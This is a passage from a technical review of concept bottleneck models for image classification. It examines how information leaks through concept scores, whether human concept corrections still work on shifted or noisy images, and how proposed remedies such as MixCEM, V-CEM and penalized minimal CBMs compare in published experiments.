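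The audit then examined how information about the species gets into the scores. The largest factor was how much of the image each score could depend on. The researchers trained encoders on the species lists alone, without the task, and restricted some of them to small patches:

| Area available to each score | Concept accuracy (%) | Species accuracy from the scores (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 95.8 | 72.1 |
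| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4 | 42.8 |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0 | 32.0 |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2 | 15.9 |

Losing clues from elsewhere in the image explains only part of the drop from 72% to 43%. Smaller patches also make shapes and patterns harder to recognize, and the fall in concept accuracy shows that some legitimate evidence was lost too. Saralajew and colleagues add that changing the image network may affect more than patch size.

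Training on the task as well as the concepts had a clearer effect. It raised the 33-pixel model's species accuracy from 43% to 55% and lowered its concept accuracy from 90% to 71%. The concept scores became more useful for predicting the species even though they described the bird less accurately.

Concept scores may also leak information through the overall strength of the image features. A typical score multiplies the length of the image's feature vector by the length of the concept's vector and the cosine of the angle between them. The angle indicates how well the image matches the concept, but the lengths explained 99.7% of the variation in scores. Fixing both lengths barely changed concept accuracy (82.8% to 81.6%) but reduced species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4%. Some of that drop may reflect harder training, so it may overstate how much information the lengths leak.

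The 37.5% is only a reference point. The marks are noisy and can't record how red a belly is, so a model that uses the color itself could do better without leakage. The audit also covers only one dataset. Even so, if a new concept model gains two points on CUB, the gain could easily come from better species recognition rather than from its concepts.

### Harder to read, or less robust?

Leakage always makes a concept layer harder to read. In the two-class example, a user who sees a score of 0.7 for black wings will think the model is slightly unsure about the wings, when it is certain about both the wings and the class. Leakage also makes the label predictor's weights misleading. In Mahinpei and colleagues' experiment with three numbers, the learned weights made one concept look more important than it was.

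Whether leakage makes the model less robust depends on what leaks. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumor grade. Whether the cancer has spread also affects the treatment, but no concept on the list describes it. The model may therefore encode signs of spread in the score for tumor grade. A doctor would misread that score, and correcting it could change the recommendation for the wrong reason. But spread is a medically sound reason to change treatment, so the leak could still help at a new hospital if the model detects spread there too. Espinosa Zarlenga goes further and defends some leakage as necessary when the concept list is incomplete.

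In the two-class example, suppose the label predictor has learned to infer the class from the four scores and gets every training image right. If the difference between 0.9 and 0.7 comes from beak length, and beak length distinguishes the species, accuracy stays at 100% on new backgrounds. If the difference comes from the background, accuracy falls to 0% when the two backgrounds are swapped. A model with rounded scores gets 50% in both cases because the concept alone is unrelated to the class, and concept accuracy is 100% throughout.

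Real models fall in between. In Cai and colleagues' test, the CEM lost most of its lead over the soft CBM on new backgrounds. That would fit a partly spurious leak, but rounding the scores didn't help. New backgrounds can also make the encoder get the concepts themselves wrong, which rounding doesn't fix. Leaked information that shifts with the input can also cause leakage poisoning, a problem that arises when a person tries to correct the concepts.

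None of these measures distinguishes a stable leak from a spurious one. On the training data, beak length and background can have the same CTL. Measuring CTL again after the backgrounds swap wouldn't help, because the scores would still determine the class, only with the classes reversed. To find out whether a leak is dangerous, researchers have to test the original label predictor, without retraining it, on data where the suspected cue has changed.

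## Do human corrections still work when the input has shifted?

Corrections still work on shifted inputs if correcting a concept replaces everything the label predictor receives about it. They help much less in models that also pass on other information from the image, because the shift affects that information too and the correction doesn't change it. The experiments simulate an expert who makes no mistakes, so they probably overstate what a real person would achieve.

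### Corrections on ordinary inputs

Koh and colleagues tested corrections, also called concept interventions, on ordinary knee X-rays in 2020. They replaced the ten predicted concept values with the true ones, one at a time, in an order they had chosen on validation data. The first two corrections lowered the error from above 0.4 grades to about 0.3. Only the joint model with too little weight on the concepts got slightly worse.

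An oracle, a program that looks up the dataset's labels, stood in for the expert. Most of those labels came from a single radiologist, so Koh and colleagues suggest that one radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone. They add that showing this would take careful studies with people.

The bird experiments corrected concepts in groups, so that a single answer settled the color of the wing, and corrected only parts that were visible in the photograph. A large gain required correcting several groups, partly because the groups were chosen at random. Corrections didn't improve the joint model, which passes raw concept scores to the label predictor. A raw score has no natural value for "present", so a concept was marked present by setting its score to the 95th percentile of its training values. A version that passed probabilities responded better to corrections but was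 less accurate without them.

Correcting a concept slightly shifts the label predictor's input, even on a familiar image. If the predictor was trained on the encoder's estimates, it has adapted to their typical errors and has not been trained on true values. This would explain the X-ray results for the independent bottleneck, whose predictor was trained on true values. It did slightly worse than the others with no corrections, but best once all ten concepts were correct. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) found that the accuracy of soft joint CBMs can dip partway through a series of corrections. Models trained with a penalty on extra information in the concept layer improved steadily, which suggests that leakage contributes to the dip.

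Training can prepare a model to use human corrections. *TRACE* (2026), which assesses from 3D scans how brain tumors respond to treatment, randomly replaces some predicted concepts with their true values during training and penalizes the model when its answers with and without these replacements differ. In tests that removed one part of the method at a time, this part contributed the most to performance. CEMs usually train with random corrections too, but only on familiar images, which doesn't prepare them for corrections on noisy ones.

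### How a noisy image spoils a correction

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues discovered this problem in 2025 and named it leakage poisoning. A CEM mixes a "present" and an "absent" vector for each concept according to the predicted probability. If a person marks the concept as present, the probability becomes 1 and the label predictor receives

$$\hat c_i = 1\cdot \hat c_i^{+}(x) + 0\cdot \hat c_i^{-}(x) = \hat c_i^{+}(x).$$

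The correction selects the right vector, but the network still computes that vector from the image x. Suppose the "present" vector for black wings is always close to (2, 1) on clean photographs and noise moves it to (0.5, −1). After the correction, the label predictor receives (0.5, −1), which it never received in training. Correcting all the other concepts doesn't help, because their vectors have moved too. A side channel causes the same problem, because corrections don't change it.

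In a plain CBM that passes probabilities, when a person marks black wings as present, the score for that concept becomes 1 whatever the image. Once every concept has been corrected, the label predictor receives the same numbers for a noisy photograph as for a clean one, so it must give the same answer.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested this by setting up to 10% of the color values in each image to their minimum or maximum, known as salt-and-pepper noise. Accuracies in percent were:

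| Model and dataset | Clean, no corrections | Clean, all concepts corrected | Noisy, all concepts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint CBM, CIFAR-10 | 77.0 | 89.3 | 89.3 |
| CEM, CIFAR-10 | 80.1 | 90.6 | 75.3 |
| Post-hoc CBM, birds | 69.0 | 83.5 | 83.8 |
| Post-hoc CBM with side channel, birds | 71.8 | 88.1 | 50.3 |

The last two rows are the clearest comparison because the models differ mainly in the side channel. Without corrections, noise reduced both to about 4% accuracy. Full correction brought the version without a side channel back to its clean level and left the other 38 points short. The side channel had been worth 3 to 5 points on clean images. (These bird results vary by 7 to 10 points between training runs, much less than the gap.)

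However, corrections don't always help a plain CBM. When the concept list was incomplete, joint CBMs that passed raw concept scores became less accurate as the oracle corrected more concepts. Those scores carried leaked information about the missing concepts, and each correction removed some of it.

The image can also affect the answer by changing the label predictor's rule. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) tested LICEM, a model whose rule can vary continuously with the input, on images mixed half and half with random noise. Its errors were very large, and correcting every concept did little to reduce them. The paper's own model has a fixed set of rules, which limits how much information the image can add. Choosing one of four rules, for example, adds at most 2 bits. But the researchers set the number of rules to the true number in each dataset, which a user wouldn't normally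 know.

### How accurate should a corrected model be?

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose a minimum standard called bounded intervenability. After a person corrects some concepts, the model should be at least as accurate on any shifted data as the best possible classifier that knows only those concept values. Suppose wing color and beak shape alone are enough to identify 30% of ordinary birds. Once someone has corrected those two properties, the model should identify at least 30% of birds in noisy photographs. If it does worse, the user would be better off ignoring the image and identifying the bird from the corrected values alone.

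Human corrections can fail even in a plain CBM when only some concepts are correct, because the wrong scores for the others still reach the label predictor. On noisy CIFAR-10 images, the joint CBM's accuracy rose gradually from 51% after the first batch of corrections to 89% after the last.

Taken literally, the standard is too strict, because no model can guarantee it for every shift. Correct concept values only help if they relate to the answer as they did in training. If a picture of a blue jay is altered to give the bird a yellow crown, a person could accurately correct the crown color to yellow. But the model has learned that blue jays have blue crowns, so the correction could move its prediction away from the right species.

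The standard also conflicts with the aim of staying accurate when the concept list is incomplete. To be accurate with an incomplete list, a model needs extra information from the image, and it has to keep that information after a correction. On a noisy image, the same information stops the correction from working.

### MixCEM: using the image only when the model is confident

MixCEM, the model that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose, tries to keep the extra information on familiar images and drop it on unfamiliar ones. For each concept, it learns a "present" vector and an "absent" vector that are the same for every image. These are the global embeddings. It also computes a residual embedding from the image for each of the two, and adds it with a weight that depends on how certain the model is about the concept:

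$$c_i^{\pm} = \bar c_i^{\,\pm} + \big(1 - H(\hat p_i)\big)\, r_i^{\pm}(x).$$

Here c̄ is the global embedding, r(x) is the residual, and H is the entropy of the predicted probability in bits. If the model gives black wings a probability of 0.99, the entropy is 0.08 and the model keeps 92% of the residual. At 0.9 it keeps only 53%, and at 0.5 it keeps none. When the predicted probability for an image is near 0.5, a correction therefore inserts a nearly constant vector, as in a plain CBM.

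The training loss has the usual terms for the answer and the concepts, plus a third that rewards the model for predicting the answer from only the true concept values and the global embeddings. The method also drops residuals at random during training, and afterwards recalibrates the concept probabilities on validation data to make the model overconfident less often.

The entropy weight works only if the model is uncertain about shifted images. Noise made a CEM's concept predictions more uncertain for bird images. A misleading background might not, because a network that has learned to treat a forest as evidence of black wings can be confident and wrong. Calibrating the model on familiar data wouldn't reveal this overconfidence.

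The third loss term may matter more than the weighting by uncertainty. When the researchers reduced its influence on a bird task with missing concepts, corrections helped less on both clean and noisy images. Skipping the calibration did less harm, and the model responded well to corrections even when the researchers removed the concept loss. Much of the benefit may therefore come from teaching the label predictor to work with true concept values, as independent training does.

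### What MixCEM gained

The tests covered birds, CIFAR-10, CelebA faces and Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2), a set of photographs of 50 kinds of animals. The researchers also made incomplete versions of two datasets, keeping 22 of the 112 bird concepts and 9 of the 85 animal concepts. On clean images without corrections, MixCEM was about as accurate as a CEM on birds and 1 or 2 points behind on AwA2 and CIFAR-10.

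The largest gain after corrections came on noisy animal images with only nine concepts, where MixCEM rose from 16.7% to 83.7% once all nine were correct. The paper reports an advantage over the CEM of up to "approx. 48%", probably meaning percentage points, since it uses the percent sign that way for other differences. That would put the CEM at about 36%, or about 57% if the figure is a relative gain. Either way, the CEM did worse than a post-hoc CBM without a side channel, which reached 73.8%.

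Among the models designed for incomplete concept lists, only MixCEM usually met the minimum standard on noisy images. It fell short on CIFAR-10 and briefly on CelebA, where the concept labels are unreliable. (The "best possible classifier" in this test was a small network trained on concept values with some of them hidden, so the standard is approximate.)

MixCEM also did better after corrections under other shifts. On images reduced to a quarter of their size, it beat the CEM and IntCEM, a CEM trained to respond to corrections, by up to 20 points. In another test, the models learned to judge whether the sum of 11 handwritten digits was large, with concepts for only five of the digits. They then had to do the same with photographed house numbers. After all corrections, MixCEM's AUROC was 31 points above the CEM's, 7 above IntCEM's and 3 above ProbCBM's. The CEM had trouble learning this task,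 so poisoning accounts for only part of the 31-point gap. ProbCBM also uses constant vectors, which is consistent with its score being close to MixCEM's.

On TravelingBirds with all 112 concepts and no corrections, MixCEM trailed ProbCBM, the plain CBM and a CBM with a side channel. The side-channel CBM's result doesn't fit the idea that constant vectors protect against misleading backgrounds, since its side channel lets the background affect the answer directly. With most concepts missing, MixCEM led IntCEM by more than 10 points after full correction.

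MixCEM helps mainly by making better use of human corrections than a CEM does. Without corrections, it is only slightly more robust. On bird images with an incomplete concept list, both models had about 74.5% accuracy when the images were clean. With 5% noise, accuracy fell to 29.7% for MixCEM and 24.1% for the CEM. Above 10% noise, MixCEM's advantage disappeared.

### Replacing the whole vector

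A simpler approach is to discard the image's contribution whenever someone corrects a concept. De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025), in *V-CEM*, built a variational concept embedding model that does this. Like a CEM, it computes a vector for each concept from the image. "Variational" means that the network outputs a normal distribution with mean μ̂ and draws the vector from it. For each concept, the model also learns two fixed points, one for "present" and one for "absent", and a penalty keeps the distribution close to the right one. Its main part is

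$$\tfrac12 \sum_j \big\lVert \hat\mu_j(x, c_j) - \mu_j \big\rVert^2,$$

where μ_j is the fixed point for the concept's current value. A correction replaces the vector with the fixed point itself. Because the penalty has kept the training vectors nearby, the label predictor should find the fixed point familiar. With no penalty, the model behaves like a CEM, and with a very strong one, like a plain CBM.

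De Santis and colleagues tested V-CEM on two tasks with handwritten digits, on CelebA faces, and on restaurant and film reviews. On clean CelebA images, V-CEM and the CEM both scored 64.5%, compared with 51.0% for the better of two plain CBMs. They then mixed increasing amounts of random noise into the inputs and corrected a random selection of the wrong concepts. The corrections had little effect on the CEM, but helped V-CEM about as much as they helped the plain CBMs. They helped ProbCBM more than V-CEM only on the film reviews.

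They tested only one kind of shift, random noise, and list this as a limitation. At the top of their noise scale, the inputs are pure noise. No person could correct concepts in such an image, so the experiment at that level measures the effect of information that only the oracle has.

On clean data, corrections slightly lowered the plain CBMs' accuracy on CelebA and the restaurant reviews, even though training had included random corrections. De Santis and colleagues suggest that the cause is low concept accuracy, about 80% on these datasets. That explanation seems incomplete, because wrong concepts should give corrections more room to help. An incomplete concept list is a more likely cause on CelebA, where the model has to predict sex and hair type from concepts such as smiling and high cheekbones. The predicted scores for these concepts can leak information about hair, which is lost when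 corrections replace them with true values. Full correction also lowered the post-hoc CBM's accuracy on clean animal images with nine concepts, from 75.8% to 73.8%.

V-CEM should have this problem too if a person corrects most of its concepts, because each correction removes useful information as well as harmful information. MixCEM keeps the useful information on clean images, where correcting all nine of the same concepts raised its accuracy from 88.7% to 98.0%.

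### Corrections that are wrong

A model that depends more on its concepts also loses more accuracy when a correction is wrong. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) compared a CEM with LDCBM, a model designed to let less information bypass the concepts. Correct values helped LDCBM more than the CEM, but setting every concept to the wrong value also reduced its accuracy more.

This doesn't necessarily mean that LDCBM needs a more reliable expert. Suppose that a correct intervention raises accuracy by G points on average, a wrong one lowers it by L points, and a share e of interventions is wrong. Intervening helps on average if

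$$(1-e)\,G > e\,L, \qquad\text{that is, if}\quad e < \frac{G}{G+L}.$$

If G is 10 and L is 30, the person can be wrong up to a quarter of the time. If the model responds twice as strongly in both directions, G is 20 and L is 60, and the limit is still a quarter. The limit does change with the inputs. On familiar images most concept scores are already right, so there is little to gain and much to lose. On badly shifted images there is more to gain, so a less reliable person can still help.

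In the bird data, crowdworkers' marks disagree with the species lists about 18% of the time, compared with 7% for Koh and colleagues' bottlenecks even with shuffled backgrounds. Replacing all the scores with a crowdworker's marks would therefore move them further from the values the label predictor is meant to receive, even after the shift. Correcting only obvious errors and leaving the scores for hidden parts alone should work better. But in most of the disagreements, the worker saw a property that the list marks as absent, so correcting a score to match what the worker saw could still lead to a wrong label.

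People have a clear advantage when the concept itself has changed, as in Bader and colleagues' pictures of altered birds. Strong noise or blur reduces this advantage because it can hide the concept from people too. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues note that MixCEM may then fail to block the poisoning, since people can't correct a concept they can't see.

Corrections also take time. The bird experiments divide the 112 concepts into 28 groups, so a full correction means answering up to 28 questions about each photograph. Choosing the most useful questions first can reduce the work, as in the X-ray experiment, where answering two questions was enough for a large gain.

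### The model's generalization or the expert's work?

After an expert corrects every concept in a plain CBM, the label predictor applies a fixed rule to the expert's values alone. The image network contributes nothing, so a shift in the images can't affect accuracy. The joint CBM's 89.3% on noisy CIFAR-10 images therefore reflects the concept list and the rule, and it would be the same if the expert entered the same 143 concept values without showing the model an image.

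The bird results test generalization even less. The full concept list identifies the species, so an oracle that enters it effectively gives the model the answer. The complete animal dataset also labels concepts by class, so it has the same problem if each animal's list is unique.

Bounded intervenability helps separate the contribution of the corrected values from that of the image, because its minimum is the accuracy the corrected values could achieve without the image. Only accuracy above that minimum is evidence that the model still gets something useful from the shifted image. MixCEM exceeded the minimum on the noisy animal images with nine concepts. Its accuracy of 83.7% was also 10 points above that of the post-hoc CBM, which used only the same corrected values. Those 10 points are a fair estimate of what MixCEM still gained from the noisy images, although the two models differ in other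 ways.

Whether correcting concepts is worth the expert's effort depends on the task. A birdwatcher may be able to see that a wing is black without knowing the species, so a model that names the species from such observations is useful even if its image network has failed. But a radiologist who can judge the joint space and the bone spurs can usually grade the knee as well, so the corrected model has to beat the radiologist's own grade, not just the uncorrected network.

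## Can leakage be removed, and should it be?

Researchers can remove most leakage, but a model with an incomplete concept list then loses accuracy, sometimes so much that it becomes unusable. The case for keeping some leakage is fairly strong when the test images resemble the training images. Whether to keep it for shifted images is still an open question, because the studies that vary leakage most carefully test on data like the training data.

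### Hard, autoregressive and stochastic layers

The simplest remedy for leakage is a hard concept layer, which rounds each concept score to yes or no. Rounding also discards the encoder's confidence, since 0.51 and 0.99 both become "yes", and a single wrong value can change the predicted species. Two later designs keep the yes/no values but are meant to predict whole combinations of concepts correctly.

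An autoregressive model predicts the concepts in sequence. If it has labeled the wing black, it uses that label to predict the tail. It samples each yes or no from its predicted probability, and repeats the whole sequence many times to get a final answer.

A stochastic concept model treats the raw scores as draws from one joint normal distribution, as Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, explain. The network predicts a mean μ for each score and a covariance matrix Σ that records which scores tend to rise and fall together. It then draws scores, converts them to probabilities and draws a yes or no from each. If a person corrects the scores in group a to the values z, the expected scores in group b become

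$$\mu_b + \Sigma_{ba}\Sigma_{aa}^{-1}(z - \mu_a).$$

Suppose the wing and tail scores each have a mean of −1 and a variance of 1, with a covariance of 0.8, and that marking the wing as black sets its score to 3, which is 4 above its mean. The tail score then rises by 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, to 2.2, and the probability of a black tail goes from 27% to 90%. On ordinary birds, this saves the user from having to correct the tail as well. On a bird with an unusual combination, the same adjustment could turn a correct tail prediction into a wrong one.

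Repeated random draws could let some leakage back in, because the average answer depends on the exact probabilities. In practice, little seems to leak. On MPI3D, a dataset of robot-arm images, stochastic models scored as low as the autoregressive model.

### Penalizing extra information

The minimal CBM (MCBM), which Almudévar and colleagues propose, keeps continuous scores but penalizes I(Z_j; X | C_j), the extra information that the usual training loss leaves unlimited. They can't compute this quantity directly, so they ask how well the concept's true value predicts the unit's output. For yes/no concepts, the penalty comes down to

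$$\gamma \sum_j \big(z_j(x) - m_j\big)^2, \qquad m_j = \begin{cases} 3 & \text{if concept } j \text{ is present} \\ -3 & \text{if it is absent,} \end{cases}$$

apart from a constant factor. Every image with a black wing should therefore give about the same score, whatever its background. The weight γ sets how strictly.

The model also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each score during training, which masks small differences. If forest photographs give 3.1 and beach photographs 2.9, a predictor given one noisy score can identify the background correctly only 54% of the time. With 100 units that each leak this much, however, it could be right 84% of the time, so a long concept list can still leak a lot.

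Almudévar and colleagues trained the same architecture on the same concepts with increasing penalties. Leakage here is the share of uncertainty about unlisted properties that the layer removes. Both columns for each dataset are in percent:

| Model | MPI3D: leakage | MPI3D: task accuracy | CIFAR-10: leakage | CIFAR-10: task accuracy | Birds: leakage | Birds: task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
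| Plain CBM | 28.1 | 99.9 | 18.5 | 73.8 | 3.8 | 77.6 |
| MCBM, low penalty | 10.7 | 92.7 | 18.0 | 72.4 | 3.4 | 78.3 |
| MCBM, medium penalty | 6.7 | 46.0 | 18.1 | 70.8 | 2.8 | 77.4 |
| MCBM, high penalty | 0.0 | 24.9 | 17.6 | 70.5 | 2.4 | 73.5 |

The penalty removed the leakage on MPI3D, along with nearly all of the accuracy that depended on it, but had much less effect on the two photographic datasets. Concept accuracy hardly changed, falling from 96.3% to 95.8% on birds.

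A low leakage figure can be misleading, though. On Shapes3D, the low penalty cut measured leakage from 18.1% to 2.5%, yet the model still identified the object's shape every time, which hard models given the same concepts couldn't do. The layer must still have contained all the information needed to identify the shape, but the leakage measure covered only the colors of the floor and walls.

### CBM-Bench

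In November 2026, Alshami and colleagues compared these remedies on CUB, PartImageNet and a subset of Pascal-Part with one object per picture and 89 concepts for 20 classes. They trained each model three times with the same type of image network.

Besides accuracy, they measured five properties. Leakage is the average CTL, the extra information about the answer in a single concept score. Localization is the share of a concept's positive evidence that lies on the named part, and they supplemented it with SUB, the pictures of birds with one altered attribute. Purity is high when each true concept matches one unit much better than any other. Output completeness tests how fast accuracy falls when they delete the most useful concepts first. Semantic coherence tests whether a concept's evidence looks alike from image to image. (They also tested five models that discover their own concepts, using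 a partly different set of measures.)

The table gives the main results in percent. The first three models are hard, and the next three are soft:

| Model | Birds: accuracy | PartImageNet: accuracy | Pascal-Part: accuracy | SUB: new attribute reported | SUB: old attribute no longer reported | Birds: evidence on named part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 72 | 9 | 58 | 33.9 | 50.2 | 38 |
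| Stochastic, covariance set per image | 73 | 10 | 70 | 33.9 | 52.1 | 37 |
| Stochastic, one covariance for all images | 73 | 10 | 52 | 30.7 | 51.1 | 34 |
| Plain CBM | 70 | 71 | 80 | 28.3 | 61.2 | 28 |
| CEM | 73 | 75 | 81 | 32.6 | 52.3 | 40 |
| MCBM | 74 | 72 | 83 | 32.9 | 58.9 | 26 |
| Ordinary network | 73 | 77 | 89 | – | – | – |

The hard models showed almost no leakage on any dataset, partly because leakage was measured one concept at a time. A predicted yes/no value that is correct at least 96% of the time can add little information about the answer beyond what the true value provides.

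Hard concepts don't reduce accuracy on birds, because each species' list of concepts already identifies it, but they reduce it by over 60 points on PartImageNet, where 40 concepts for 158 classes support only about 12% accuracy. The encoders were right on 98% of concepts, so better concept recognition could add at most 2 or 3 points. The rest of the soft models' accuracy must come from leakage.

Hard models also lose accuracy for reasons other than a weak concept list. On Pascal-Part, the two stochastic models are both hard and use the same concepts, but their scores differ by 18 points. Alshami and colleagues say that hard models are often difficult to optimize.

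Removing leakage didn't help the detectors recognize altered birds. The two SUB scores sum to 82–86 for the hard models and 85–92 for the soft ones, compared with 100 for guessing. The CEM's sum of 85 is far below the 133 that Bader and colleagues reported, which supports the suspicion that their CEM was unusual.

Localization was poor for both hard and soft models, at 11 to 17% on PartImageNet and 6 to 7% on Pascal-Part. The scores are low partly because the parts are small, with many in Pascal-Part covering less than 3% of the image. The method used to locate evidence affects the scores even more. A second method raised the bird scores to between 53 and 68%, and a third lowered most of them to below 30%. The third method's ranking of the models on birds did not correlate with the rankings from the other two, so we can't use the last column of the table to determine which model relies on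 the right part of the image.

The MCBM result is hard to use as evidence about the penalty. MCBM's 72% on PartImageNet is far above what the true concepts support, so the chosen penalty left most of the leakage in place. Its concept accuracy on birds was also only 72%, compared with about 96% in the original paper. A model that marked almost every concept as absent would score above 72%, so the benchmark's version may not have worked as intended.

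Alshami and colleagues combine leakage, localization and purity into an "intervention risk" and find that soft models are more accurate but have a higher risk. They call the score a heuristic and don't correct any concepts to check whether it predicts the effect of doing so.

### The case for keeping some leakage

In 2026, Espinosa Zarlenga argued that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Concept labels are expensive, and nobody can list in advance every property that a future task will need. Language models can write longer lists, but models built on those lists still tend to perform worse than ordinary networks. When the listed concepts don't determine the answer, the model has to get the missing information from the image. A model that blocks leakage but uses the same incomplete list explains no more of the task and is less accurate, so there seems to be little reason to choose it.

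The proposal is to control leakage so that corrections still work. Suppose we can split each concept's representation into a part C̄ᵢ that a correction changes and a remainder Rᵢ, and write R for all the remainders together. Espinosa Zarlenga calls the leakage benign if

$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C) \quad\text{and}\quad I(Y; \bar C_i \mid R_i, \hat C_{-i}) \approx I(Y; C_i \mid C_{-i}),$$

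where the subscript −i means all concepts except i. The first condition, sufficiency, requires the remainder to hold everything in the image that bears on the answer and isn't in the concepts. The second, localization, requires whatever concept i adds about the answer to sit in the part that a correction changes.

To train for this, the method adds the error on the answer after replacing all the predicted concepts with their true values:

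$$L_{\text{int}} = L_Y\big(f(g(x \mid C := c)),\, y\big).$$

If the second condition already holds and the label predictor is flexible enough, minimizing this loss is equivalent to maximizing sufficiency. No such proof exists for localization. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that localization arises because networks tend to learn simple solutions, and using a concept value that training already supplies is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere.

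The main experiment kept only 22 of the 112 bird concepts. A strict independent CBM got 47.6% of species right. A hybrid model, with 500 unnamed units beside the 22 named ones, got 73.3% when trained with the new loss and recognized the concepts about as well as the strict model. Correcting the hybrid's concepts helped only when it was trained with this loss. Its accuracy then rose as the oracle corrected more concepts, eventually passing the strict model's accuracy with all 22 correct.

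An ordinary network trained with this loss but no concept loss also learned to respond to corrections. Training overwrote 22 of its neurons with the true concept values. Those neurons came to predict their concepts with an average AUROC of 0.81, which is decent evidence for the idea about simple solutions. Models whose extra information survives a correction gave similar results in tests on four more sets of concepts, including one for 717 classes of scenes.

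But most of the 26-point gain on birds may come from the unnamed units making up for the encoder's errors in predicting concepts, rather than from filling gaps in the list. Marcou and colleagues used a reduced list of the same size and found that a linear classifier given the true concept values gets 84.9% of species right, while a hard CBM gets 47.9%. The hard CBM therefore loses 37 points because its encoder gets concepts wrong. A better encoder could in principle achieve the same gain without leakage.

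Results on Animals with Attributes 2, cut to 9 of its 85 concepts, are stronger evidence for keeping leakage. The true values of those nine concepts allow at most 76.2% accuracy. A hard CBM reaches 68.2% and a CEM reaches 91.9%, so at least 15 points of the CEM's accuracy must come from information beyond the nine concepts.

Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also tested the new loss in a stochastic model with unnamed units. With 500 such units, correcting concepts had almost no effect on accuracy without the loss, but a strong effect with it. In this design, a correction also updates the unnamed units through the covariance matrix. However, the update only adjusts values that the network first computes from the image, so a noisy image would still affect the answer.

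### What the defense leaves out

Espinosa Zarlenga calls it a legitimate concern that leaked information can include shortcuts that fail under distribution shift. The paper sets this concern aside on the grounds that all neural networks learn shortcuts. None of its experiments use shifted test images.

That is reasonable in a paper about accuracy and corrections, but it leaves out the reason for expecting concept layers to generalize better, which is that the layer was supposed to block an ordinary network's shortcuts. The first condition for benign leakage also doesn't distinguish shortcuts from sound evidence, because it requires the remainder to hold everything that predicts the answer in the training data. In TravelingBirds, for example, a model whose remainder encodes only the background would satisfy the condition. A side channel like the hybrid model's can also cause leakage poisoning.

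### Can people still read the model?

Leakage makes a concept layer harder to read, and critics such as Almudévar and colleagues add that changing a leaky unit affects more than its concept. Their penalty removes some accuracy, but they don't regard this as a loss because that accuracy came from information outside the concepts. As the penalty increased, the units also aligned more closely with the concept labels and shared less information with one another.

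Espinosa Zarlenga replies that these claims are hard to test without an agreed definition of interpretability, and that a leaky model can score just as well on the usual measures. For each species, the paper compared the five largest weights in the label predictors of the hybrid and strict models. On average, 4.3 of the five matched, about as many as for two strict models trained from different random starts (4.5). Without the new loss, only 2.0 matched.

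This shows that both models use the named concepts in similar ways, but not how much the 500 unnamed units contribute. If the units range from 0 to 1, five weights of 2 can add at most 10 to a species' score, while 500 weights of 0.1 can add up to 50. The 26-point difference in accuracy suggests that the unnamed units matter a lot.

A hard CBM with a fixed rule seems able to explain its predictions fully even when its concept list is incomplete, contrary to another claim in the defense. Its concepts may not explain why a bird belongs to a species, but they fully determine which species the model will predict, and a user could recompute the answer by hand. A user can't do this with the hybrid model. Someone who has to justify each decision could reasonably prefer the less accurate model, at least where 48% accuracy is acceptable.

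### When corrections stop partway

The loss L_int rewards a model for doing well once all concepts are correct, but a busy user will correct only a few. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (October 2026), Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, studied what happens when only some concepts are corrected.

They first prove that a correction can do unlimited damage even when localization holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as you like. The proof uses a model that encodes a missing property relative to a named one. For example, the named concept might be "black wing" and the missing one "long beak", with an unnamed unit that records only whether the two values differ. The label predictor works out the beak from this unit and the wing score. If the encoder gets the wing wrong, the predictor still gets the beak right,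 because the unnamed unit was computed from the same wrong value. If a person then corrects the wing score, the unit doesn't change, so the predictor gets the beak wrong.

Suppose the answer is a number, 1 for a black wing plus 3 for a long beak, and the encoder gets the wing wrong in 10% of images. The prediction for each of those images is off by 1 before correction and by 3 after it, so the average squared error across all images rises from 0.1 to 0.9.

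This result undermines the two conditions as a guarantee of useful corrections more than it undermines the training method. The label predictor in the proof learned only from uncorrected scores, whereas L_int trains it on corrected ones. Espinosa Zarlenga had also noted that the conditions can't ensure useful corrections by themselves, because whether a correction helps also depends on the label predictor.

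To test the training method, Verghese and colleagues trained 10,500 small hybrid models on artificial data with five named concepts and 2 to 15 hidden ones, then checked every possible set and order of corrections. They call a set of corrections harmful if it makes the average error on the answer higher than with no corrections. Without a special loss, 84% of correction sequences included a harmful set along the way. With the L_int loss, correcting all the named concepts helped on average, but some partial sets of corrections were still harmful.

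On birds, they drew up 80 different lists of 50 concepts, trained three hybrid models on each, and followed 512 random orders of correction. The second loss in the table, L_mono, penalizes any single correction that raises the error:

| Training | Change in loss after all corrections | Largest increase partway | Sequences with a harmful state | Accuracy before corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special loss | +0.0198 | – | – | 77.9% |
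| L_int | −0.0019 | 0.0054 | 91.2% | 78.2% |
| L_int and L_mono | – | 0.0004 | 51.4% | 78.1% |

The 91.2% figure counts any increase in average loss, however small, so it makes the harm look worse than it is. With L_int, the typical worst point was about a quarter as bad as full correction without L_int. Still, a user who stops early may be better off making no corrections at all. Harm also increased as the concept lists explained less of the task, which is the situation in which leakage is defended as necessary.

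The study limits the defense without refuting it. Leaky models can be accurate and can benefit from full correction, as Espinosa Zarlenga said, but good performance after full correction is not enough to show that leakage is benign. Adding L_mono removed most of the damage with almost no loss of accuracy, though about half of the sequences still contained a harmful state. The "out-of-distribution" states that Verghese and colleagues discuss are unusual combinations of values inside the model, and the test photographs are ordinary.

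### The test that would settle it for shifted data

To test whether leakage helps or hurts under distribution shift, researchers would have to vary leakage while keeping the concepts, training data and encoder the same. The MCBM experiments come close because only the penalty changes between versions, but each version trains its own encoder, and the test images come from the same distribution as the training images.

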